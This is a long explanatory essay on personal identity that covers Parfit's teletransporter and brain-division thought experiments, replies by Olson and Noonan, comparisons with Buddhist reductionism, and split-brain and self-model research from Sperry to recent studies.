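Parfit's best-known example is a machine called the Teletransporter. It records the state of every cell in his body, destroys the body, and sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds an exact replica from new matter. The replica remembers pressing the button and has a cut on his lip from that morning's shave. People disagree about whether this would be a fast way to travel or a way of dying.

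In a later version, the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner leaves the original body intact but damages its heart. Parfit, with a few days to live, talks to his replica on a screen. The replica promises to look after his children and finish his book. Most people would say the man on the screen is someone else, and that Parfit's prospects are nearly as bad as ordinary death. Parfit claims they are about as good as ordinary survival. His arguments for this claim come from two other cases.

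### The Combined Spectrum

The Combined Spectrum is a range of possible operations. At the near end, surgeons do nothing to Parfit. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with cells modelled on those of the film star Greta Garbo at thirty. The person who wakes up has lost a few of Parfit's memories, has gained a few of Garbo's, and enjoys acting, which Parfit did not. Further along, the surgeons replace more cells, and the person is less like Parfit and more like Garbo in body and mind. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and make a replica of Garbo out of new matter.

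Changing both body and mind matters to the argument. The British philosopher Bernard Williams described a man who learns that a surgeon will replace his memories with Napoleon's and then torture him. The man would still dread the pain, which suggests that he survives as long as his brain does. Replacing someone's cells with exact duplicates suggests instead that a person survives as long as his psychology does. In the Combined Spectrum, physical and psychological continuity are lost together. The man at the near end is certainly Parfit, and the woman at the far end is certainly not.

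If there is always a definite answer to "Will it be me?", then somewhere along the range the answer must change from yes to no. But neighbouring cases differ only by a few cells and one small psychological change, and it is hard to believe that so little could make the difference between living and dying. Carrying out the operations wouldn't reveal where the line was either. At some point the patients would stop claiming to be Parfit, but we would have no reason to trust their beliefs about who they were.

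Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range the question is empty. "He will be me" and "he will be someone else" are two descriptions of the same outcome, as in his example of the club that stopped meeting and perhaps started again. Someone who knew which cells the surgeons would replace, and with what effects, would know everything about what would happen.

Parfit accepts that this resembles the ancient puzzle of the heap, in which someone removes grains of sand one at a time and no single removal seems to turn the heap into something else. With heaps, we are happy to draw an arbitrary line, say at ten grains. We could likewise stipulate that a person survives if he keeps at least half his cells. But an arbitrary line could not justify treating an operation just on one side of it as survival and the next as death.

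The conclusion is hardest to accept if the person who wakes up will be in agony, because it seems that I must either feel that agony or not. In *A Response*, a reply to the philosopher Grant Gillett, Parfit agreed with Richard Swinburne, who believes in souls, that a pain cannot be "partly mine". But he denied that anything is left to discover once we know that someone will feel all of the pain and how that person will be related to me. This is consistent, though it does little to remove the sense that he has left something out. A believer in souls would expect people to have that sense, but so would Parfit, who thinks that nearly everyone holds a false belief about personal identity.

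The Combined Spectrum shows at most that identity can be indeterminate. Someone could accept this and still think that identity matters a great deal whenever there is a definite answer. To show otherwise, Parfit needed a case in which Relation R holds but identity does not.

### My Division

Parfit starts from two operations he thinks he would survive. In the first, surgeons put his whole brain into the body of his identical twin. He would wake up in that body, since getting a new body is only the extreme case of getting a new heart or new lungs. In the second, surgeons transplant half of his brain and destroy the rest. He would survive this too, since people have survived strokes and injuries that disabled one half of the brain.

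Suppose that Parfit is one of identical triplets. His body is fatally injured, and so are his brothers' brains. Surgeons put one half of his brain into each brother's body, and two people wake up, each with Parfit's character and apparent memories of his life. Parfit has to assume that the two halves have the same abilities and that surgeons could also divide the lower brain, though dividing the lower brain will probably never be possible. But he thought the strangest part, the splitting of one consciousness into two streams, had already happened in epileptic patients whose hemispheres surgeons had disconnected.

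The patient could not be both of the people who wake up. They might live far apart, forget each other's faces, and meet years later for a game of tennis, and it would be very strange to say that one man was playing against himself. Nor could he be just one of them, because the two halves are exactly alike and nothing would make him one rather than the other. The best description seems to be that he is neither. Yet if identity is what matters, he should regard the operation as nearly as bad as death. Parfit objects, "How could a double success be a failure?"

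If we call the person with the left half of the brain Lefty, the argument runs as follows.

1. If surgeons had destroyed the right half, Parfit would have survived as Lefty.
2. When both transplants succeed, Parfit is neither Lefty nor the other person.
3. In both cases Parfit has the same relation to Lefty, who has the same half of his brain and the same memories, plans and character. The only difference is that a second person wakes up elsewhere.
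4. The existence of that second person cannot turn a relation as good as survival into one nearly as bad as death.
5. So when both transplants succeed, Parfit still has what is worth wanting in survival, although nobody afterwards is him.
6. So identity is not what matters. What matters is something present in both cases, which Parfit takes to be Relation R.

He also puts this as a formula, PI = R + U, where PI is personal identity, R is Relation R, and U is uniqueness, meaning that R holds between me and only one future person. Uniqueness may have some value. If Parfit divided, each of the two resulting people would want to write the same book, and the woman he loves could not give both of them her undivided attention. But one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher, fulfilling two ambitions that he could not fulfill in a single life. Parfit compares anyone who still regards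 division as death to a man who refuses a drug that would double his remaining years because he thinks it would kill him.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Parfit supports this step with a case in which a surgeon drops the right half of Parfit's brain on a concrete floor. On Parfit's account of identity, he then wakes up as Lefty, but if the surgeon had not dropped that half, he would not have woken up as anyone. Williams objected to such accounts because he held that whether I am some future person should depend only on how that person is related to me, and that a trivial fact should not decide something so important. Parfit finds both requirements plausible and argues that no account of identity can meet them. Relation R can meet similar requirements, because Lefty is related to Parfit in the same way whatever happens to the right half. Parfit takes this as a further reason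 to care about R.

### Did someone survive the division?

Eric Olson challenges the claim that nobody survives, and Noonan (2024) explains and extends his objection in *The Fission Argument for the Unimportance of Identity Cannot Be Correct*. Olson thinks Parfit relied, without argument, on a very generous view of which objects exist. On this view, every region of space and time that is full of matter contains a material thing with exactly those boundaries. One such thing consists of Parfit's body up to the operation and Lefty's body from then on. Another consists of Parfit's body and then the other person's. The two coincide before the operation, as two bus routes may share a street before they separate.

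Parfit might need such objects because, for him to travel with half of his brain, there must be something that is first the size of a man, then the size of half a brain, and then the size of a man again. The generous view guarantees that such a thing exists. Someone with a sparser view could say, as animalists do, that removing a brain only moves an organ and leaves the human animal behind.

But it also guarantees that someone who existed before the division still exists afterwards. Identity and Relation R are then both present, so the case fails to separate them. People who think identity matters can say that division is not like death because someone survived it. Olson therefore thinks the argument supports at most a weak claim, that I have reason to care about a future person if that person is either me or someone who now coincides with me. Parfit wanted the stronger claim that this reason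 never comes from anyone's survival, only from psychological continuity.

Noonan argues that Parfit faces a problem even without the generous view. He says a person cannot cease to exist unless something happens to that person. When a man's long-separated wife dies, he becomes a widower, but nothing has happened to him. Likewise, whether surgeons destroy or save the right half makes no difference to what happens to Lefty. So if Lefty existed before the operation in the case where they destroy it, he also existed before the operation in the case where they save it. A hole can cease to exist without anything happening to it, because we can get rid of it by lowering the ground around it, but Noonan doubts that many people will want to say that persons are like holes.

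This is a serious objection, because it uses the same idea as Parfit's fourth step. Parfit thinks what happens in another room cannot affect what matters to him, and Noonan thinks it cannot affect who exists. But accepting Noonan's version means accepting that two people already shared Parfit's body and thoughts before the operation, because the same reasoning applies to the person with the right half. Parfit called such a proposal by the American philosopher David Lewis elegant and ingenious, but denied that it solved the problem.

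The weak claim is also odd. Suppose someone who now shares my body will have none of my memories, plans or character after an operation. It isn't clear why sharing a body today should make me care about that person's future. A psychological connection seems a better reason to care. But this is close to what Parfit set out to prove, and if Olson and Noonan are right, My Division does not prove it.

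Parfit also argued that if identity just consists in Relation R holding uniquely, then whatever importance it has must come mainly from R. Noonan replies that this argument is much contested and, following Olson, that it too depends on the generous view. A simpler doubt is that a thing's importance does not always lie in what it consists of. A person's body consists of particles, but nobody concludes that only the particles matter. So Parfit has to show that the importance of identity lies mainly in R.

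### Could a soul fill the gap?

People who believe in souls can answer both of Parfit's cases. They can say that the soul departs at a definite point in the Combined Spectrum. In My Division, they can say that it goes with one half of the brain, the other, or neither, and that there is a fact about which, even if we don't know it.

Parfit thinks this makes sense, and says there might have been evidence for it. He imagines a Japanese woman who seems to remember being a Celtic warrior and burying a bracelet beside a particular ancient stone. Archaeologists dig there and find the bracelet in earth that nobody has disturbed for two thousand years. If most people could do this, we might have to conclude that something other than the brain carries memory. If brain damage either left psychological continuity intact or destroyed it completely, we would also have evidence that this carrier is all-or-nothing.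 Instead, we find that memory and character depend on the brain and can fade by degrees.

A believer in souls could reply that the soul has nothing to do with memory or character, so none of this evidence is relevant to it. But then, as Locke and Kant saw, one soul might replace another and take over all its memories. This could have happened to you several times today without you or anyone else noticing. If we had such undetectable souls, every question about identity would have a definite answer, but it would be hard to see why anyone should want to keep the same soul.

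### Whether imagined cases are evidence

Nobody has divided a person in this way or sent one to Mars by radio. The American philosopher W. V. Quine warned that when we ask what being the same person requires in unprecedented circumstances, we assume our words have a force beyond what our past needs gave them. According to Parfit, Ludwig Wittgenstein would also have objected, because he thought our concepts depend on certain facts and that we should not consider cases in which those facts no longer hold.

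Parfit answered that he used the cases to find out what we believe, not how we use words. People who imagine standing in the Teletransporter feel sure that they will either live or die, rather than being merely baffled, which shows that they think of their own survival as all-or-nothing. He also distinguished cases that are only technically impossible from those that break the laws of nature, and pointed out that even cases that break those laws can be useful, as when Einstein asked what he would see if he travelled alongside a beam of light.

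This is a good defence of using the cases to find out what people believe, but Parfit also treats some of our reactions to them as evidence about what is true. He asks us to distrust our conviction that there must always be an answer to "Will it be me?", and then to trust our judgement that division is not as bad as death. He argues that the two differ because only the conviction requires a further fact for which we have no evidence. Still, someone who finds division as frightening as death is not obviously mistaken, and Williams's story of the surgeon shows how easily the description of a case can change our reactions to it.

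### The glass tunnel

Parfit found his conclusion a relief. While he believed in the further fact, he wrote, his life "seemed like a glass tunnel" through which he moved faster each year towards darkness. When he changed his mind, the walls disappeared and he felt that he was living in the open air. Other people seemed closer, and he became less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about theirs.

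Parfit also cared less about dying. He told himself that no future experiences would be linked in certain direct ways to his present ones, instead of thinking "I shall be dead". Some less direct links would remain, since people would remember him and might act on his advice. Imagining himself in the middle of the Combined Spectrum and going through the arguments again briefly "stunned" his concern for his future, which he thought would be useful if he ever faced torture or a firing squad. His arguments cheered him up, unlike Hume, whose own sceptical arguments made him gloomy until he had dinner and played backgammon.

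Parfit said that he was only reporting the effects on himself, and that other people might react differently. The arguments convinced him when he reflected on them, but he expected that he would always doubt them at some other level. He compared this to looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, knowing that he was safe but still feeling afraid. He might be tempted to pay the higher fare for a spaceship when he was about to press the teletransporter's green button. In his reply to Gillett, he wrote that his belief in the further fact came back whenever he forgot the arguments.

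Parfit's belief in a further fact was therefore partly like the illusion that two equal lines differ in length, which persists even in people who know the lines are equal. But his feelings about death did change, at least for a while, whereas knowing the lines are equal doesn't change how they look.

The change is not obviously a comfort. Parfit noted that if teletransportation is about as good as ordinary survival, then ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and replicated, because it never included the special relation that people fear losing. Ehring (2021) goes further in *What Matters in Survival*, arguing that no relation to a future person, including Relation R, gives anyone a basic reason for special concern. He calls this view Survival Nihilism, and it is close to what Parfit named the Extreme Claim.

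### How Buddhist is the view?

Parfit worried that his claims might be merely "part of one line of thought" in modern Europe and America, and was glad to find that the Buddha would have agreed with them. In an appendix he reprinted several Buddhist passages, including Nāgasena's statement that his name is only a name and Vasubandhu's exchange about who remembers if there is no soul.

Hanner (2018), in *Buddhism as Reductionism*, points out that this gave Parfit a motive for reading Buddhists as reductionists, since their agreement supported his claim to have found a truth about all people. By 1995 Parfit had come to think that Buddhist texts deny persons altogether. He called their position eliminative reductionism and his own constitutive reductionism. Hanner suggests that the new label let him keep citing Buddhists in support while disagreeing with them. According to the Buddhist magazine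 Tricycle, Parfit told an interviewer that he did not accept the Buddhist no-self view because he believed that persons exist. But this belief conflicts only with the views of Buddhists who reject persons even as a useful way of speaking, and scholars disagree about whether Vasubandhu was one of them.

Many of those scholars have argued in Parfit's terms, which Hanner thinks has caused confusion. James Duerlinger sided with Siderits in calling the Buddhist view reductionist, while James Giles called it eliminativist. Each adjusted the definitions to fit the texts and his own purposes, so two scholars could mean different things by the same word. Hanner is sympathetic to the comparison with Parfit, but thinks philosophers would learn more if they also studied Buddhist thought in its own categories. He adds that readers who approach Buddhist ethics through Parfit tend to concentrate on breaking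 the person down into parts and neglect what Buddhists do with the person who exists by convention.

Parfit's reductionism is also narrower than Vasubandhu's. Parfit is a reductionist about persons, whereas Vasubandhu is a reductionist about all wholes, including pots, so the brains and bodies in Parfit's account would not count as ultimately real by Vasubandhu's test. Parfit's claim that a complete description of reality could leave persons out resembles the idea of ultimate truth, but he has no general theory of two kinds of truth. Hidalgo (2024), in *Parfitian or Buddhist reductionism?*, thinks the more radical Buddhist version is better. He argues that it can support Parfit's claims that identity is not what matters and can be indeterminate, and that it can withstand objections Mark Johnston raised against Parfit's version.

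Parfit and Buddhists also disagree about rebirth. Parfit thought that well-attested memories of past lives would be evidence for something like a soul. Buddhists accept past lives but deny the soul, because they think one life can cause the next as one lamp lights another. If they are right that a causal series is enough, Parfit conceded too much to his opponents. The Japanese woman's bracelet would show that something besides a brain can carry memories, but that something could still be a series of events rather than a soul.

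## What neuroscience shows about the unity of the mind

Parfit's division case drew on epileptic patients whose hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. He believed that these patients had two streams of consciousness. Many neuroscientists thought so too, but some now argue that such a patient is still a single conscious subject.

The surgeons had cut the corpus callosum, the main cable of nerve fibres between the left and right hemispheres, to stop severe seizures from spreading. Roger Sperry put the number of fibres at over 200 million in *Forebrain Commissurotomy and Conscious Awareness* (1977). He ran the early experiments at the California Institute of Technology with his student Michael Gazzaniga.

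### Two minds in one skull

Each hemisphere receives visual input from the opposite side of the point a person is looking at, and mostly controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left hemisphere can speak. A picture flashed briefly to the left of that point therefore reaches only the mute right hemisphere. In the classic experiments, split-brain patients said they had seen nothing but picked out the matching object with the left hand. Touch works in much the same way. *New findings in split-brain science* (Fernandez, 2025) gives an example from the psychologist Michael Miller, in which a patient with closed eyes holds a comb in the left hand. The patient cannot say what it is but, when asked to use it, runs it through their hair.

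Doctors who examined split-brain patients in the 1940s found no consistent symptoms, because in ordinary life the eyes move and both hemispheres see nearly everything. Colwyn Trevarthen used polarising filters to show each hemisphere of split-brain monkeys a different pattern in the same place. One hemisphere learned to choose circles and avoid crosses, while the other learned the reverse from the same series of rewards.

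Sperry wanted to know whether the mute right hemisphere had a sense of self, so he tested two split-brain patients with a contact lens that blocked half of what they saw. Using only his right hemisphere, a 21-year-old known as L.B. gave a thumbs-up to Churchill and a thumbs-down to Hitler and Castro. When he saw his own photograph, he gave a thumbs-down with a sheepish grin. The emotion a picture evoked quickly affected the patient's tone of voice, probably through the brain stem, which the surgeons had left intact. But the patient could say only things like "something nice", and had to guess what the picture was. Sperry concluded that the split-brain operation leaves "two conscious minds or selves within the one cranium".

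*A Divided Mind* (LeDoux, Wilson and Gazzaniga, 1977) describes a patient whose right hemisphere could answer questions. P.S., a boy whose seizures had begun at about two, could not speak from his right hemisphere but could spell with Scrabble letters. The experimenters asked questions aloud with the key words missing and flashed those words to the right hemisphere. He spelled "Paul" when asked "Who are you?" and "automobile race" when asked what job he would pick, though he regularly said aloud that he would be a draftsman. He also rated sixteen words separately with each hemisphere. The right hemisphere's ratings were more negative in one session, on a day when he was aggressive and hard to manage. A month later, when he was calm, the two sets of ratings agreed on twelve of the words. P.S. was unusual, because few right hemispheres have so much language.

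These results count against a self that cannot be divided, such as the one Descartes believed in. A believer could say, as the neurophysiologist John Eccles did, that the soul stays with the speaking hemisphere. But then the other hemisphere knows its own name and has career plans without having a soul. The results do not count against selves in general, because if Sperry was right, the patients had two.

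The philosopher Roland Puccetti went further and argued that everyone has two minds. He reasoned that a person can survive the loss of either hemisphere, and that cutting the connection between them leaves two minds, so there must have been two all along. This doesn't follow, because cutting a bar magnet in half produces two magnets where there was only one before. Sperry thought that the normal self is single and spans both hemispheres.

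### Made-up explanations

Some of the patients also explained actions whose causes they did not know. Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describes a patient whose left hemisphere saw a chicken's foot while his right hemisphere saw a snow scene. Each hand then pointed to a card related to what the opposite hemisphere had seen, and the left hand chose a shovel. When asked why, the patient, who could not put the snow scene into words, immediately said that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere but invented explanation. Gazzaniga attributed it to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere.

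*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a patient called TJ. She was copying patterns with coloured cubes, a task at which the right hemisphere is usually better. With her right hand she could not even arrange four cubes in a square, and she said something was wrong with her eyesight. Then she switched to her left hand and quickly made most of the patterns.

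People with intact brains confabulate too. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed volunteers pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but in some trials they used a conjuring trick to hand over the other photograph instead. The volunteers noticed in only about a quarter of these trials. In the rest, they defended a choice they had not made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

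Confabulation is evidence against an inner executive who makes each decision and knows why. This conclusion resembles the Buddha's claim that nobody has full command of the aggregates. Confabulation doesn't show that people never know their own reasons. Sperry's patients sometimes said "Now, why did I do that?" instead of making up a reason. It also doesn't show whether a single subject has the experiences, since a subject could be badly informed about itself.

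### One subject or two

Pinto, Neville and colleagues (2017), in *Split brain*, tested two patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery, as scans confirmed. The patients could not compare a picture on the left with one on the right, which fits the classic account. But they could report that something had appeared anywhere in view, and did far better than chance at saying where it was, how it was tilted and what it was. They did equally well whether they answered with either hand or by speaking, even on trials where they felt confident. The researchers concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves one conscious perceiver. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, likewise reported that automatic processes were split and conscious ones were unified.

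Volz, Hillyard and colleagues (2018), in *Unifying control over the body*, replied that one hemisphere can pass hints to the other. A tiny movement of the eyes or face might show where something appeared. They cite L.B., who could name digits from 2 to 9 flashed to his right hemisphere but took longer for larger ones. He admitted that he counted silently until a number "stood out". His answers alone would have suggested that he simply saw the digits. Volz and colleagues object that the 2017 study gave no reaction times for spoken answers, which might have revealed this strategy. They also say that the study's patients could transfer a picture's location between hemispheres but not its identity, which is hard to reconcile with the above-chance identification that Pinto's team reports.

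Those who think split-brain patients have two streams of consciousness also have direct evidence. When experimenters flashed "hot" to one hemisphere of a patient called J.W. and "dog" to the other, he drew a fire and then a dog on top of it, but never a hot dog. In a visual search task, split-brain patients found the target about twice as fast when the display was divided between the hemispheres, while people with intact brains were no faster. This is good evidence that the hemispheres search independently, but weaker evidence for two conscious subjects, because healthy brains also do many things in parallel.

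Researchers from both sides, including Volz and Pinto, jointly wrote the review *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020). They define the question as whether all the experiences in a brain belong to one first-person perspective, and agree that the evidence cannot yet answer it. Two subjects might coordinate so well that they look like one, or one subject might have experiences that do not fit together, as when a film's sound and picture are out of step. They suggest asking a patient to choose freely among four options and signal the choice by imagining something, while a scanner reads each hemisphere separately. If the two hemispheres' choices were unrelated, it would be hard to maintain that there was only one chooser.

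The review also treats it as a serious possibility that there is no whole number of subjects, or that two subjects share some experiences and not others. Parfit would have been comfortable with this, since he thought questions about identity could lack an answer. His division case needs only two separate people at the end, so it still works even if Pinto is right. But he could no longer call a divided stream of consciousness an established fact.

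*Hemispheric disparity theory* (2026) presents the puzzle as three claims that cannot all be true: each person has one mind, produced by one integrated brain; split hemispheres produce two separate conscious experiences; and split-brain patients' experience, as reported and observed, is largely unified. It rejects the first claim and argues that even normal unity is only apparent. This conclusion seems premature. If a patient's reports come mostly from one hemisphere, they could sound unified whether or not the other hemisphere had its own stream of experience. That would tell us little about people whose hemispheres are connected.

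### A centimetre of fibres

In 2025 a group that included Gazzaniga, Miller and Volz published two studies of new patients. One patient was BT, whose surgeon had meant to cut the whole corpus callosum but stopped because an artery was becoming congested, leaving about a centimetre intact at the back. This part normally carries visual information, so the researchers expected BT to be able to combine what he saw on the two sides but not what he felt with his two hands.

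Bekir and colleagues compared him with three patients whose surgeons had cut everything. In one test, the researchers touched a blindfolded patient's finger and asked the patient to indicate the spot on the same hand, or the matching spot on the other hand. The table shows the number of correct answers.

| Test | BT (1 cm left) | NR (complete cut) | TJ (complete cut) | LJ (complete cut) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
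| Locating a touch on the same hand | 10 of 10 | 7 of 8 | 26 of 26 | 3 of 4 |
| Locating it on the other hand | 10 of 10 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 30 | 0 of 3 |
| Naming an object in the right hand | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 5 |
| Naming an object in the left hand | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Counting fingers shown on the right | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 3 | No result |
| Counting fingers shown on the left | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 3 | No result |

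BT behaved as if his corpus callosum were whole, and brain scans were consistent with this. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two hemispheres stayed coordinated in patients with partial cuts, even when only a centimetre was left. This coordination broke down across the brain only in patients with complete cuts. The result is less surprising given that Sperry's article had already mentioned animal studies in which a centimetre at the back was enough.

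Bekir and colleagues think their results are evidence against Pinto, since patients with complete cuts could not respond with either hand to a touch on one of them. TJ's score of 4 out of 30 is striking, because guessing would have produced seven or eight correct answers. Some of the other differences are very small. NR named three objects and BT named four, but NR's result counts as a failure and BT's as a success only because three just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The patients answered the visual test only by speaking, so it could not show whether they would have done better using their left hand.

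The two sides may also be partly describing different stages of recovery. The patients with complete cuts had surgery between six months and three years before testing, and BT about six years before. Pinto's patients had theirs decades before, and according to Discover, his team acknowledged that their brains might have reconnected in new ways. Miller suspects that BT's brain rerouted signals through the remaining fibres, but nobody tested BT soon after the operation.

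Miller suggests that the back of the corpus callosum alone may be enough for unified consciousness. This goes beyond the studies' findings, because they measured behaviour and coordinated brain activity. They do support a more modest claim, that the unity we can observe depends on communication between parts of the brain, can persist with very little of it, and doesn't require a single place where everything is combined.

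This bears on the problem Hume could not solve, of what binds perceptions into one mind. According to integrated information theory, a leading theory of consciousness, experiences belong to one subject when the parts of the brain that produce them share more information with one another than with anything else. The theory therefore predicts two subjects after a complete cut. Recurrent processing theory, which ties consciousness to feedback within the brain's sensory areas, allows one mind to have experiences that are not integrated. If Pinto is right, integrated information theory faces a serious problem, and a bundle theorist who relied on it would need another explanation of what unites perceptions.

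### Feeling that another body is mine

The sense of owning a body is easier to manipulate than the unity of consciousness. In the rubber hand illusion, which Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen described in 1998, a volunteer's real hand lies behind a screen, with a rubber hand in full view. An experimenter strokes both hands with paintbrushes, in the same place and at the same time. Many volunteers come to feel the touch where they see the rubber hand, and some say the rubber hand seems to be their own. When they close their eyes and point to the hidden hand, they point too close to the rubber one. The illusion is much weaker if the strokes are out of sync.

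In 2007 two groups tried this with whole bodies. Bigna Lenggenhager and colleagues, including the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, filmed volunteers from behind and used goggles to show them their own backs two metres in front of them. While an experimenter stroked their backs, many felt that the body they saw was theirs. When the experimenters then moved them and asked them to return to where they had been standing, they went too far towards where they had seen the body. Henrik Ehrsson touched volunteers' chests out of sight while moving a rod just below the cameras filming them from behind. The volunteers reported that they felt they were sitting behind their own bodies, and they sweated more when he swung a hammer below the cameras.

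Peter Lush and colleagues found in 2020 that people who respond readily to hypnotic suggestion also report a stronger rubber hand illusion, so expectation may produce part of the effect. Ehrsson's group disputes this. Either way, the brain works out which body is a person's own from sight, touch and the position of the limbs, not through direct awareness, and it can get the answer wrong.

None of this is evidence against an owner of experiences. A volunteer may be wrong about whose hand it is, but doesn't doubt that they are the one feeling the brush. If anything, Ehrsson's volunteers resemble Garfield imagining himself in Usain Bolt's body, since they felt that they themselves had moved.

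### Losing the sense of self

Some people say that the sense of being anyone can disappear. Researchers who study psychedelic drugs call this ego dissolution, and measure it by asking people how far they agree that, for example, they lost all sense of self. In 2016 Robin Carhart-Harris and colleagues scanned the brains of twenty volunteers on LSD and on a placebo. Those who reported more ego dissolution had weaker connections between two regions involved in memory and in placing oneself in a scene. In 2024 Joshua Siegel and colleagues scanned seven people many times before, during and after a large dose of psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms. It disrupted coordinated brain activity more than three times as much as a stimulant did. The effect was strongest in the default mode network, a set of regions active when people think about themselves, their past and their future.

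These findings do not establish that this network produces the self. The drugs also change vision, mood and the sense of time, and a correlation across twenty people cannot show which brain change goes with which experience. The network also has many functions unrelated to the self. The findings fit best with a sense of self that has several parts, such as a life story, a location and a body, which can weaken separately. Defenders of a minimal self still have to address whether a bare sense that the experience is mine remains when all of these parts are gone.

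Meditators describe a lasting change in how their experience is organised, which *Awakening as a Trait-Level Transformation of Consciousness* (Ihalainen, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) calls awakening and distinguishes from a special state. The paper draws on Hindu and Buddhist texts, interviews, questionnaires and brain imaging, all selected for relevance, and reports no new experiment. An awakened person still hears sounds and feels emotions but does not automatically take them as "me" or "mine". They also react less strongly, spend less time judging themselves, and organise experience less as a story running from past to future.

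In one study they use, published in 2020, Jeffery Martin interviewed people who said they lived like this all the time. Many described less rumination and a steady sense of being present. By contrast, most of the ninety awakening experiences that Steve Taylor and Krisztina Egeto-Szabo analysed lasted only minutes or hours, although people often said their outlook had changed permanently.

The evidence for lasting change is still thin. It comes mostly from people looking back and describing themselves, often in words they learned from a teacher. The published validation of one of the main questionnaires comes from a study at a commercial well-being programme. Ihalainen and colleagues call the changes "awakening-like" and avoid saying that the people in these studies were awakened. They also distinguish the changes from depersonalisation, a disorder in which people feel detached from themselves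 and are usually distressed, numb and less able to cope.

Yoga and Buddhism both teach people to stop identifying with their thoughts and feelings. Yoga's followers describe the result as pure awareness, free of body and mind, and regard this awareness as the true self. The early Buddhist texts say that the same five aggregates still arise, but nobody regards them as their own. If meditators in both traditions undergo much the same change, we cannot tell from the change alone which tradition is right.

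### A model and a story

In *Being No One* (2003), Metzinger argues that the experience of being someone comes from a model the brain builds of the whole organism, including its posture, heartbeat, feelings, thoughts and history. The organism needs this model to control itself, but cannot recognise it as a model because the processing that builds it isn't open to introspection. Metzinger calls such a model transparent because we look through it as we look through a window. He compares the brain to a flight simulator that simulates the pilot as well as the flight.

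The theory explains the illusions. In the rubber hand experiment, the model includes the wrong hand, and because the volunteer cannot recognize the model as a model, the rubber hand feels like theirs. The theory also explains why people who know how the trick works still have the feeling. Metzinger draws a much stronger conclusion: "Nobody ever was or had a self."

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett thought of the self more as a character in a story. In *The Self as a Center of Narrative Gravity* (1992), he compares it to an object's centre of gravity. A centre of gravity explains why a chair tips over, but it has no mass, and no physicist would look for it among the chair's atoms. A hoop's centre of gravity is in empty space. Dennett held that the self is also an abstraction, the point around which the stories people tell about themselves, and others tell about them, cohere. The patient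 with the shovel was continuing such a story after losing track of some of the facts.

Dennett thought there might be no fact about how many selves a divided brain has, just as there is no fact about whether Sherlock Holmes had a mole on his shoulder blade, because Conan Doyle never settled it. This is a good reason not to worry about resolving the dispute over Pinto's patients if the question is about characters in a story. It is less convincing if the question is whether one subject or two would feel a pain, since a newborn can presumably feel pain before it has any story to tell.

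Metzinger's self-model doesn't require language, so an animal might have one, while Dennett's self requires the ability to tell stories about oneself. They also draw different conclusions. Dennett compares the self to a centre of gravity, which isn't an illusion, since engineers can be right or wrong about where it is. His selves are therefore quite close to Garfield's persons, who exist in the way that roles do, and anyone who accepts them can go on talking about people as before.

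### From "constructed" to "unreal"

The fact that the brain constructs the sense of self does not by itself show that the self is an illusion, though popular accounts often draw that conclusion. The brain also constructs our perception of cups from patterns of light on the retina, and we are no more aware of that processing than of the processing behind the sense of self, yet cups exist. Even the rubber hand illusion depends on a system that usually identifies people's own hands correctly.

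A drug that removes the sense of self without ending experience shows only that experience can go on without that sense. It doesn't show that the self was never there, since people can lose the feeling of something that still exists, such as a lip numbed by a dentist's injection.

A better argument is based on whether the sense of self would be any different if there were no self. We trust our perception of a cup because, in normal conditions, we stop seeing the cup when it is taken away. If the brain would produce the same conviction of being one lasting owner whether or not such an owner existed, that conviction is not evidence of one. Split-brain patients provide some support for this argument. They report feeling unchanged after the operation, so if Sperry was right that they have two minds, a person can feel like one mind without being one. If Pinto is right, their reports may be accurate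 and don't support the argument.

Even this argument gives us reason only to distrust the feeling. To conclude that there is no self, we must also show that nothing else requires a self. Vasubandhu argued this way when he said that neither perception nor inference reveals one. Neuroscience supports his case on memory, decision and control of the body, where researchers find many interacting processes and no single executive. It offers less support on the unity of experience at a given moment, because researchers still disagree about what produces that unity and even about when it is present.

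Metzinger says that the brain's self-model represents the organism, and organisms exist. If "self" means a separate owner that stays the same for life, the model misleads us whenever it makes us feel like one. But someone who thinks that each of us is simply a living human being can accept nearly all of Metzinger's science and say that each person's brain contains a fairly accurate model of that person.

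## The case that a self, or something that does its work, exists

The Nyāya philosophers defended an eternal soul, but most recent defenders of the self claim much less. They agree with Parfit and the Buddhists that no separate owner stands behind a person's experiences, but they think something else fills the role that owner was supposed to fill. It might be a subject that exists only within experience, a living animal, an agent who has to decide what to do, or the central character of a life story. These differ in how long they last, which matters for explaining why a pain forty years from now should worry someone today.

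### Experience as always given to someone

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi is the best-known defender of a minimal self. In *The Experiential Self* (2011), he asks readers to imagine seeing a green apple, then a yellow lemon, and then remembering the lemon. By the end, both the object and the kind of experience have changed. Yet the first and last experiences differ less than one of mine differs from one of yours. Both are present to me in a way they are present to nobody else. Zahavi calls this "for-me-ness" or "mineness" and identifies the minimal self with it.

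For-me-ness concerns how an experience is present to me, not what it is an experience of, so it isn't an extra ingredient like a sour taste. Hume looked for a self and found only perceptions. Zahavi and Kriegel reply that for-me-ness doesn't require a separate item that could be found apart from everything else in the mind. If they are right, every perception Hume found already had it.

Zahavi follows the French philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre, who argued that people are aware of their experiences even when they aren't reflecting on them. If this awareness were a second experience directed at the first, the second would either be unconscious or need a third experience to make it conscious, and so on without end. Sartre found both options unacceptable and concluded that a conscious experience includes awareness of itself. His argument won't persuade the philosophers and psychologists who accept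 the first option and hold that an unconscious thought about an experience makes it conscious.

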